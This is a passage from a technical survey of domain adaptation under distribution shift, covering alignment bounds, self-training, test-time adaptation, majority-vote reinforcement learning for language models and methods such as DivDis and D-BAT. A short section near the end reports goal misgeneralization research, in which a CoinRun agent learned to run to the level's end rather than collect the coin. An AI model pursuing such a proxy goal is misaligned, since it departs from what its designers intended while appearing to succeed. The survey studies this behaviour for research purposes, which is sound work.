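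eₛ(h) + eₜ(h) ≥ ½(J_Y − J_Z)².

The proof uses the same logic as the argument about shares. The classifier predicts from the features, so its predicted class frequencies cannot differ between the two domains by more than the feature distributions do. If the true class frequencies differ by more than that, some predictions must be wrong.

This lower bound is often weak. With perfectly aligned features and class frequencies of 50% and 90% in the two domains, it is about 7%, compared with 40% from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not always tight. In their one-dimensional example, the class frequencies are equal, so the bound is 0, although the errors add up to 1.

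They also write that if class frequencies differ significantly, reducing the source error and the feature distance "will only increase the target error". The theorem doesn't prove this, because it only sets a minimum for the combined error, and a network without adaptation may be well above that minimum. If class frequencies differ by two percentage points, the unavoidable error from perfect alignment could be two points, which is small compared with DANN's gain of nearly 12 points on the ten digits.

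Their experiments do show that too much alignment can reduce target accuracy. In four transfers between digit datasets with different class frequencies, DANN's target accuracy rose in fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while its accuracy on the source training data kept improving. A learner without target labels would not see this decline. The decline is consistent with the lower bound, but the network may also have been matching the wrong digits to each other, as in the one-dimensional example.

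Low divergence between domains may be misleading even when no model has been trained to align them. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) points out that under label shift, the probability of each label given an input can change substantially while the divergence between input distributions stays low. It therefore uses the divergence between the joint distributions of inputs and labels instead, but a learner cannot estimate this without target labels.

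### Aligning features within each class

One response is to align the features class by class. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, call this condition generalised label shift:

Pₛ(z | y) = Pₜ(z | y) for every class y,

where z stands for the features. Ordinary label shift requires the inputs within each class to stay the same. Here only the features have to, so a seven from one set of handwriting may look different from a seven in another as long as the network gives them similar features. The class frequencies may change freely.

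Under this condition, a classifier has the same error rate on each class in both domains. If its worst error rate on any source class is b, then

eₛ(h) + eₜ(h) ≤ 2b.

A classifier that misclassifies at most 3% of each source class therefore misclassifies at most 3% of target examples, even if the share of positives rises from 50% to 90%.

Without target labels, the learner cannot align classes directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead estimate the target class frequencies from a confusion matrix, as Lipton and colleagues did for label shift. They use the estimates to weight the source examples and align the weighted source features with the target features. In the example with 50% and 90% positives, positive source examples have a weight of 1.8 and negative ones 0.2. The weighted source then has 90% positives too, so the limit on accuracy disappears.

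This matching is necessary for generalised label shift but not sufficient. It is sufficient if each class has its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in both domains. Suppose 90% of the target is positive, but the network has swapped the classes, so that positive target examples have the features of negative source examples and vice versa. A classifier that is perfect on the source then labels only 10% of the target positive, so the learner estimates that 10% of the target is positive and weights the source to match. The weighted source features now align perfectly with the target features, but every target prediction is wrong.

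The conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) gives the domain classifier the product of the features and the label predictor's class probabilities. The domain classifier can then detect differences within each predicted class. But if it cannot distinguish the domains even with this information, the predictions must have the same distribution in both. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues therefore also applies to CDAN, and that it holds for any number of classes.

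They added estimated class weights to DANN, CDAN and a related method, and reported better accuracy, especially when class frequencies differed greatly. But in a larger comparison by Garg and colleagues, class weights in the training loss of a similar method made almost no difference on images.

### Allowing the source to cover more than the target

Wu and colleagues proposed a weaker form of alignment that doesn't require estimates of the class frequencies. Target features must fall where source features also occur, but need not occur equally often. For a chosen constant β, the condition is

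Pₜ(z) / Pₛ(z) ≤ 1 + β for all features z.

Setting β to 0 gives exact alignment. If positives make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, a network that keeps the classes separate and correctly matched has a target-to-source ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for positives and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for negatives. Any β of at least 0.8 allows these ratios.

One way to train for the condition is to use the domain classifier to sort the source examples in each batch by how much they resemble target examples, and use only the top 1/(1 + β) for alignment. With β at 1, this leaves out the half that looks least like the target. On the artificial data where DANN scored 59.1%, this method scored 99.9%, and most other versions of relaxed alignment exceeded 99% with β at 2 or 4. Some versions did badly with β at 0.5, which is below the required 0.8. Without target labels, we can't tell how large β has to be, and a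 larger β weakens the guarantee.

The condition alone also allows swapped classes. To rule them out, Wu and colleagues assume that target inputs form connected groups with one label each, and that every group overlaps with the source. Suppose the source contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs, while the target contains medium-sized and large ones. A path of gradually larger cats then connects the large cats to the medium-sized ones that the source covers. If the features change smoothly with the input and the source classes are well separated in feature space, a network that placed the medium-sized cats with the cats and the large cats with the dogs would also place some target features in the gap between the two classes.

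Their theorem allows for exceptions:

eₜ(h) ≤ (1 + β) eₛ(h) + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃.

Here δ₁ is the share of target features that violate the ratio condition, δ₂ is the share of the source outside the well-separated regions, and δ₃ is the share of the target without a suitable path to the source. If β is 0.8 and the source error and all three shares are 1%, the target error is at most 9.4%.

The learner can assess the first two shares without target labels, but not δ₃, because a suitable path must keep the same label throughout. Once the constants are fixed, however, δ₃ doesn't depend on which features the network learns, unlike λ, so a person can judge the assumption from knowledge of the task. The assumption fails in Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional example, where the domains do not overlap. Wu and colleagues accept that adaptation may also work in such cases, but their theory doesn't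 explain when.

Several labelled sources allow another kind of assumption, about how domains vary. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses them to learn how the relations between the label, its causes and its effects vary across domains. It assumes that these relations vary in only a few ways, and that each domain has its own mixture of the same components. A new domain then adds only a few unknown parameters. Under further conditions, the unlabelled target inputs determine these parameters and therefore P(y|x). The medical test is a simple case, since the share of positive results determines the prevalence if only the prevalence varies. If the target changes in a way that none of the sources did, such as a reversed test, the learner can again fit the target inputs well and get the labels wrong.

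## Training on the model's own predictions in the target domain

A source model often labels most target inputs correctly before any adaptation. Self-training uses these predictions as training data for a new model. One round has four steps:

1. The current model predicts a label for each unlabelled target input.
2. The learner keeps the most confident predictions as pseudo-labels and drops the rest.
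3. It trains a new model on the pseudo-labels as if they were true.
4. The new model replaces the current one, and the next round begins.

The pseudo-labels are derived from the current model and the target inputs, so they add no new information, and any improvement depends on how those inputs are arranged. The usual assumption is that each class forms one or more clusters, with few inputs between clusters, and that the current model labels most of each cluster correctly. If this holds, a new model whose decision boundary runs through the gaps between clusters corrects the remaining mistakes.

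A related method, entropy minimisation, trains the model to make confident predictions on target inputs. The entropy of a prediction is

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the classes y,

where p(y) is the predicted probability of class y. With two classes, it is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 for complete certainty. Reducing it makes the class that the model already favours more probable, and training on a pseudo-label has the same effect. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, note that the two methods are equivalent in certain settings if the learner updates the pseudo-labels at every training step.

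### Small shifts and large ones

Suppose the source inputs of class 0 lie within 0.2 of −1, those of class 1 lie within 0.2 of +1, and the classes are equally common. The source model predicts class 1 for inputs above a threshold of 0. Each round of self-training sets the threshold midway between the inputs with pseudo-label 0 and those with pseudo-label 1.

If every input shifts by 0.5, the clusters move to −0.5 and 1.5. The old threshold still labels both correctly, and retraining on those labels moves it to 0.5, midway between the clusters.

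If every input shifts by 1.5, the clusters move to 0.5 and 2.5. Both are above the threshold, so every pseudo-label is 1. The new model predicts 1 everywhere and is wrong on half the target, and further rounds change nothing. Keeping only confident predictions doesn't help, because the model is most confident about the cluster farthest from the threshold, which is also labelled 1. A clustering method could find the gap between the two clusters, but the inputs alone would not show which cluster belongs to which class.

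Now suppose the learner also has unlabelled inputs from two intermediate points, after shifts of 0.5 and 1.0. It retrains on each of these sets in turn and then on the target inputs, and the threshold moves to 0.5, then 1.0, then 1.5. Every pseudo-label is correct, and the final model makes no errors on the target.

This works only if retraining moves the threshold. After the first shift, a threshold of 0 fits the pseudo-labels as well as 0.5 does. If the threshold stayed at 0, the second shift would centre the class-0 cluster on it, and half of that cluster would get the wrong label.

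### Gradual domain adaptation

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied this step-by-step procedure. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes one step as

hₜ = the model f that minimises Σ ℓ(f(x), hₜ₋₁(x)), summed over the unlabelled inputs x of domain t,

so each model supplies the labels for the next.

One of Kumar and colleagues' tests was to predict whether the student in an American high-school yearbook portrait was male or female. The source was the oldest 2,000 photographs, from 1905 to 1935, and the target was 2,000 photographs from 1969 to 1973. Another 14,000 unlabelled photographs covered the years between. A second test used handwritten digits rotated by up to 5 degrees in the source and by 55 to 60 degrees in the target, and a third used artificial data with two drifting classes. The table gives accuracy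 on the target.

| Method | Artificial data | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, unchanged | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Gradual self-training on the portraits used eight times as many unlabelled photographs as self-training on the target alone, so the comparison between them is uneven. Training on everything at once scored five points lower than the gradual method with the same photographs, although its score is uncertain by three points.

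The theory measures a shift by the farthest that any input has to move to turn one domain's classes into the next domain's. Call this distance ρ, and let γ be the margin that training tries to keep between the inputs and the boundary. Kumar and colleagues assume that ρ is smaller than γ, that class frequencies stay the same, and that some linear classifier does well in each domain. With unlimited unlabelled data, the loss after T steps is then at most

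(2 / (1 − ρ/γ))^(T+1) × the source loss.

The loss here is at least as large as the error rate, because it also penalises correct predictions near the boundary. If ρ is half of γ, the factor is 4, so a source loss of 0.1% could grow to 25.6% after three steps. A source loss of 0 stays at 0, as in the example with two clusters. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss grows exponentially, so no general guarantee for this method can rule out such growth. But they also proved a better result for classes with round normal distributions: gradual self-training finds the best classifier at every step if it starts close enough to the best one. The classes must stay far apart relative to each shift, because otherwise the learner could not distinguish a domain that had stayed the same from one in which the two classes had swapped places.

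Gradual self-training needs intermediate data in which individual inputs change only a little at each step. Kumar and colleagues built another sequence of digit datasets in which a growing share of the images had the full rotation and the rest had almost none. Each dataset resembled the one before, but gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as self-training directly on the target. Similarly, in the example with clusters, mixing in a few inputs from the clusters at 0.5 and 2.5 would not help, because the source threshold mislabels the cluster at 0.5 however few inputs it contains.

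The experiments also confirmed that self-training must push the model to change. Accuracy on the rotated digits was 83.8% with regularisation and 45.8% without it. More data did not close the gap, whereas in ordinary supervised training regularisation matters less as data increase. Training on soft labels, which are the model's probabilities rather than its chosen classes, gave 44.1%. The old model already fits its own probabilities perfectly, so training on them does little to move the decision boundary.

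### Correcting wrong labels from their neighbours

Gradual adaptation keeps each shift small so that most pseudo-labels are right. Wei and colleagues studied when training can correct the wrong ones. They treat two inputs as neighbours if small changes to each, such as a slight crop of an image, can produce the same result. A class has an expansion factor of c if every sufficiently small set V of its inputs satisfies

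P(neighbours of V) ≥ c × P(V),

or the neighbours make up the whole class. A large c means that no small group of inputs is isolated from the rest of its class. The theory also requires neighbours to belong to the same class almost always. The share of inputs for which a small change can alter the true label is μ.

The learner then trains a model to agree with the pseudo-labels and to give each input the same label after any small change. If the two clusters shift by 0.9, the class-0 cluster runs from −0.3 to 0.1, and the old threshold mislabels a quarter of it. A model that treats neighbours alike must give the whole cluster one label, and it labels it all 0 because three quarters of the pseudo-labels there are 0. After a shift of 1.5, every pseudo-label in the cluster is wrong, so the model has no correctly labelled neighbours to learn from.

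If fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong and c is above 3, Wei and colleagues' theorem states that

error of the new model ≤ 2/(c − 1) × error of the pseudo-labels + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

The c in this formula cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of wrong pseudo-labels in the worst class. In the example with a shift of 0.9, that share is a quarter. If inputs within 0.3 of each other are neighbours, c is 4 and μ is 0. The pseudo-labels are wrong for 12.5% of the target, so the theorem guarantees an error of at most 8.3%, though the new model would make none.

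This guarantee places no limit on the divergence between the domains, since the source matters only through the pseudo-labels it produces. But checking that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong in every class requires target labels. Expansion is also hard to check, because it is a property of the whole distribution and the images in a real dataset are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore searched the outputs of an image generator and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images, which supports the expansion assumption for generated images.

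### Pseudo-labels for choosing a model

Self-training can spread a model's mistakes because the new model learns from them. Weill and Wang use pseudo-labels more cautiously. In their method, described earlier, every candidate model trains on true source labels, and pseudo-labels only help choose between candidates with different complexity penalties.

Soft labels are better for this purpose. If a patient has a 70% chance of illness, a hard label of "ill" would favour a candidate that predicts illness with near certainty, whereas a soft label of 0.7 favours one with accurate probabilities. Weill and Wang also give the model that produces the pseudo-labels a very small penalty. This makes its predictions noisier but less biased, and noise, unlike bias, tends to average out over many target inputs.

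Their guarantee depends on an effective sample size, n_eff, which is roughly the number of labelled target examples that the source data are worth. Up to logarithmic factors, the chosen model's excess loss over the best possible model is at most of the order

n_eff^(−2a/(2a+1)) + 1/n₀,

where n₀ is the number of unlabelled target inputs and a, which is at least 1, increases with the smoothness of the functions in the model class. If no input is more than B times as common in the target as in the source, n_eff is at least n/B for n source examples. It can be much smaller. For one kernel, if source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every target input is exactly 0.5, n_eff is of the order of √n.

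A harder shift requires fewer target inputs, because the shortage of relevant source data then limits accuracy more. With 10,000 source examples and a = 1, the second term becomes negligible at around 464 target inputs for a mild shift and at around 22 for a harder shift where n_eff is 100. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation has to work on inputs as they arrive, usually in small batches. *Tent* (2020) introduced a widely copied method that minimises the average entropy of the predictions on each batch. It changes only the network's batch normalisation layers, which transform an internal signal z into

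a × (z − m)/s + b.

Tent recomputes the mean m and the spread s from the current batch and updates the scale a and the offset b by gradient descent. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes many later methods that keep the entropy objective but change which inputs or parameters they use. EATA, for example, updates the model only on inputs whose predictions have low entropy.

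Recomputing the mean can correct a shift that self-training cannot. After the shift of 1.5, the clusters are at 0.5 and 2.5, and a large batch with equal numbers from each has a mean of 1.5. Subtracting this mean returns the clusters to −1 and +1, where the source threshold works again.

The repair depends on the batch containing the expected mix of classes, because subtracting the batch mean amounts to placing the threshold at that mean. If 95% of the batch belongs to class 1, the mean is 2.4. The class-1 cluster runs from 2.3 to 2.7, so the model mislabels a quarter of it. A small batch can have a skewed mix by chance. If the two classes are equally common, a batch of four has a one-in-eight chance of containing only one class, and the mean then falls inside that class's cluster. A stream that arrives in blocks of one class, such as footage from a camera that films only cars for an hour,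 causes the same problem even with large batches.

Over time, entropy minimisation can also make a model useless, because assigning every input to the same class with certainty gives an entropy of 0, the lowest possible. Each update starts from the last one, so a mistake that changes the model affects its later predictions. Longer experiments contradict the claim in *Tent* that entropy minimisation, unlike other self-supervised tasks, needs no limits on how far the updates go.

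### Collapse over long streams

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested adaptation on streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the previous standard test. They applied two kinds of corruption to each image, such as blur and noise, and gradually increased one while reducing the other. They kept the difficulty constant within each stream, so a fall in accuracy could not come from harder images.

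Their own method, RDumb, adapts by entropy minimisation but restores the original model every 1,000 batches of 64 images. ETA is EATA without the penalty for moving away from the original weights. CoTTA learns from a second copy of the model and resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. The table gives average accuracy over the streams for a standard image classifier.

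| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch mean and spread only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Six of the seven published methods that update the model's parameters did worse than no adaptation on at least one level of difficulty. EATA was the exception, but with a different type of network, a vision transformer, it scored 38.5% on the medium streams, below both the unadapted model (42.0%) and RDumb (50.2%). The method that recomputes only the mean and spread never collapsed, because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next.

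Resets work because the model adapts faster than it collapses. On single corruptions, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 batches and then fell more slowly than it had risen. Press and colleagues chose the reset interval of 1,000 using labelled images with other corruptions, but doubling it lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. They also found that the network's weights kept growing during entropy minimisation, but the sharp growth came only after accuracy had collapsed, too late to serve as a warning.

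The long-run decline also occurs outside artificial corruptions. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports it on DomainNet and on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of familiar objects. It also affects newer methods that take their pseudo-labels from a mean teacher, a slowly changing average of the model's past weights, although the averaging should in theory prevent collapse. The same paper criticises RDumb because accuracy drops sharply after each reset, which matters if the system must always be reliable. If recovery takes 200 batches, accuracy is below its best for about a fifth of each cycle.

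### Majority votes as labels for language models

A language model can also learn from unlabelled test questions. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which needs no solved examples. For each question:

1. The model generates 64 answers.
2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Each answer that matches it gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0.
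4. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

The process repeats with new votes from the updated model. The table shows the share of single answers that were correct before and after training on each test's own questions. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
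| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test also raised its scores on the others, so the model learned more than answers to particular questions. On MATH-500, its accuracy came close to that of the same model trained with the true answers.

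The gains are surprising because many pseudo-labels were wrong. On AIME 2024, the vote among Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers was initially right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the true answer is 12 and the model answers 15 three times, 12 once, and six other numbers once each. The vote picks 15, but the six other wrong answers still rightly get a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this effect a "lucky hit" and credit it for much of the method's success on hard questions. But the 92% makes the rewards look more useful than they are, because in this example training would encourage 15 and discourage 12 along with the six other answers.

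### Sharper answers or new ability

Suppose a model is trained on two questions, and training on one doesn't affect the other. On question A, 40% of its answers are correct and the most common wrong answer appears 20% of the time. On question B, 20% are correct and the most common wrong answer appears 40% of the time. The model's average accuracy is 30%. If training rewards the most common answer, the model eventually gives that answer every time, so accuracy rises to 100% on A and falls to 0% on B. The average is now 50%, although the model has learned no new answer and no longer finds the correct answer to B.

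He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all such methods produce this sharpening if their rewards come only from the model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. In their experiments, accuracy consistently rose and then fell, and the timing of the fall depended on the model's initial knowledge rather than on the training setup. They report that training on small test sets was safer and avoided collapse even when all the initial majority answers were wrong.

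Training on each question separately would only reinforce the model's initial majority answer, so its accuracy could at best match that of the initial majority vote. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments on AMC, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above that limit, so some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right. All questions share the same network, so learning from one can help with another.

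Some of this improvement may come from changes in how the model writes its answers rather than from better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500 and 36.3% on the middle level, which suggests that many failures had a cause other than difficulty. Its answers to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, or word pieces, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those questions was 71.2%.

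Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems for three models. They classified 44.5% of problems as solvable before training, 0.7% as newly learned, and 21.6% as degraded, meaning that the model could solve them before training but became less accurate on them. The degraded share varied widely between models on MATH-500, from 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B to 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so the degradation was not visible in the average.

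The dispute is partly about what counts as learning. If a model's share of correct answers to a problem rises from 20% to 90%, a user who asks once is more likely to get a correct answer, even though the model could already produce it. But there is little evidence that the training creates completely new abilities, and the gains depend heavily on what the model could do beforehand. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports gains of up to 28 points where a model already suited the task, and almost none where it didn't.

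### Attempts to stop wrong answers taking over

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of a wrong vote. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or it may be right but lose the vote by chance. Drawing more samples helps only in the second case. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over three samples is right 65% of the time, and a vote over 63 samples is right about 95% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, going from three samples to 63 lowers the chance of a correct label from 35% to about 5%.

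Lin and colleagues look for warning signs in how often the majority answer changes from one training step to the next. On MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B eventually got wrong or degraded on, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none by the last third of training. The majority answer changed often at first and then settled, before overall accuracy visibly fell. Because the model may also settle on the right answer, their method, TTRL-Guard, also records whether a problem's answer was ever in dispute. It weakens rewards while votes are unstable, gives small rewards to common minority answers, and skips some updates on problems where a disputed answer has become dominant.

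| Model | Before training | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

These are averages over four mathematics tests. A rival method, SCOPE, scored slightly higher on Llama, at 29.6%. Lin and colleagues emphasise a 54% relative improvement over TTRL on AIME 2025, from 15.6% to 24.1% with Qwen2.5-7B. But that test has only 30 questions, so the gain is equivalent to two or three more correct answers.

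Other methods change which answers earn a reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) encourages varied answers. Majority-vote accuracy on AIME 2025 improved early and then largely levelled off under ordinary TTRL, but kept improving when answers were more varied.

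In *Co-RL* (2026), models label questions for each other. The paper proves, in a simplified setting with two possible answers, that a model trained on its own votes moves towards whichever answer it already favours. When two models train on each other's votes, each one's accuracy rises if the other's vote is more likely to be right than wrong, and falls if that vote is more likely to be wrong. A model that favours the wrong answer can therefore improve if the other favours the right one, but two models that favour the same wrong answer will reinforce it.

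## Choosing between rules that fit the source equally well

Self-training starts from whichever rule the source model has learned, which may be the wrong one. A dataset is underspecified if several rules fit it about equally well but disagree on other inputs. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that models with equivalent held-out accuracy can behave very differently on stress tests.

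The coloured-shapes source is underspecified. The shape rule and the colour rule both fit it perfectly, but so do two mixed rules, one that predicts 1 for anything red or circular and one that predicts 1 only for red circles. All four label red circles 1 and blue squares 0.

### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network received a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result.

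The rules "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent's training scores couldn't show which one it had learned. Ordinary training produces a single model, with no indication that another would have fitted equally well. Which model it produces depends on the biases of the network and the training method, which often favour the feature that is easiest to learn. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned colour rather than shape.

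The model's confidence does not help either. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out that a model that relies on a misleading feature can be confidently wrong, so a learner that requests labels only where the model is uncertain will miss these mistakes. For example, a model that has learned the colour rule may be certain that a red square has label 1.

Training levels that separate the two goals can solve the problem. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. In their maze experiments, however, agents kept relying on location until the goal could appear across a fairly large region. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains the agent on levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible reward. This method doesn't require knowing the misleading goal in advance, but it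 assumes that the agent can train on levels where the goals differ and that the rewards there are reliable. Those rewards play the same role as labelled target examples.

### Independent predictions in DivDis

If labels on separating examples are scarce, the learner can first use unlabelled target inputs to find several rules, then use the labels to choose between them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with a method called DivDis. It trains one network with several output layers, or heads, on top of shared features. Each head must fit the source labels, while the heads' predictions on target inputs must be as independent of each other as possible. The training objective is

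Σ L(fᵢ) + c₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + c₂ Σ R(fᵢ),

where the first and last sums run over the heads and the middle one over pairs of heads. L is a head's loss on the source, and the constants c₁ and c₂ set the weight of the other terms. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target:

I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))], summed over the predicted labels a and b.

The mutual information between two heads' predictions is 0 if knowing one prediction doesn't help to predict the other. In the coloured-shapes target, the colour and shape rules each predict 1 for half of the inputs. Each of the four combinations of their predictions occurs for a quarter of the inputs, which is one half times one half, so their mutual information is 0. No other pair of the four rules has zero mutual information, so the objective favours these two simple rules.

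Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because two heads can disagree on every target input while using the same feature, if one reverses the other's predictions. Such a pair has the highest possible mutual information, so the independence objective rules it out. But a head that gives every target input the same label is independent of all others, so the term R penalises heads whose predicted class frequencies differ from an assumed set, usually those of the source.

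After training, the learner chooses a head in one of three ways:

- It requests labels for the target inputs on which the heads differ most, and keeps the most accurate head.
- It uses labels for randomly chosen target inputs.
- A person looks at which part of an image each head relies on, and picks the sensible one without any target labels.

To test DivDis, Lee and colleagues removed every source example that contradicted a misleading feature. Waterbirds consists of images of water birds and land birds pasted onto water and land backgrounds, and they deleted the 240 training images in which bird and background did not match. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and misleading feature in the target. The first task uses Waterbirds, the next four use photographs of celebrities, and the last is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts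 it or does neither.

| Label to predict | Misleading feature | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Relation between sentences | Words such as "never" | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

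The comparison favours DivDis because it had unlabelled target inputs and usually 16 target labels, while the other methods had no target data. A more evenly matched test gave two rival methods labelled target examples as well. DivDis with four labels outperformed both with 128, although it was still the only method with unlabelled target inputs.

Finding different rules mattered more than choosing between them. On the bird task, an ordinary ensemble of two independently trained networks scored 34.8%, and using labels to pick the better network raised the score only to 36.0%. Both networks had the same biases, so neither had learned to recognise the birds reliably. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes a similar problem with language models that write code. When a task description is ambiguous, repeated samples often follow the same interpretation, so their agreement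 is not evidence that the description was clear.

The advantage of DivDis is smaller when the source already contains some examples that contradict the misleading feature. On the original bird dataset, with the 240 mismatched images restored, DivDis scored 85.6% and JTT, which trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first got wrong, scored 86.7%. On the original celebrity dataset, DivDis scored 55.0% and JTT scored 81.1%. These results used labels for the misleading feature to choose each method's settings. When the settings were chosen without those labels, DivDis did better on both datasets.

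DivDis produced a modest gain on real chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in their chest, so a model could learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737.

### Maximum disagreement in D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a method called D-BAT at about the same time. It trains separate models one after another. The first learns from the source in the ordinary way. The second must fit the source labels too, but disagree with the first on unlabelled inputs. With two classes, it minimises

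source loss + α × average of −log(p₁q₀ + p₀q₁),

where p₁ and p₀ are the first model's probabilities for the two classes, q₁ and q₀ are the second model's, and α sets the importance of disagreement. If the first model gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 1.71 when the second model agrees exactly and 0.20 when it gives class 1 a probability of 0.1.

Their argument assumes that the true rule fits the source. If it does, the first model's error on the target cannot exceed its largest disagreement there with any rule that fits the source. Searching for the rule that disagrees most with the first model gives both an estimate of how badly that model might do and an alternative to it.

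Pagliardini and colleagues proved that D-BAT finds the shape rule in a case like the coloured-shapes example, if the first model has learned colour and the unlabelled inputs are all red squares and blue circles. In an experiment with coloured digits, where colour and shape predicted the source labels equally well, D-BAT raised target accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2%. The higher figure is for the better of two models, which they chose using validation data; they could not have identified it from source examples alone.

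They also tested unlabelled inputs from outside the target distribution. One task was to tell cars from trucks when every source image also contained a digit that revealed the correct label. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3% with unlabelled images from the target, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed other things, such as frogs and cats. In tumour detection, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled slides from the target hospital and to 88.8% with slides from another hospital. On photographs of household objects, D-BAT did not clearly change a single model's accuracy.

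Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT can fail when telling the two domains apart is easier than learning a new feature. Zech and colleagues' network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from almost perfectly. A second model trained with D-BAT could therefore copy the first model's predictions at the source hospital and reverse them at the target hospital, without learning anything more about pneumonia.

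### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept or goal from the setting where it was learned to a new one. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues applied an algorithm called ACE to the game that Langosco and colleagues had used. ACE belongs to Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong works.

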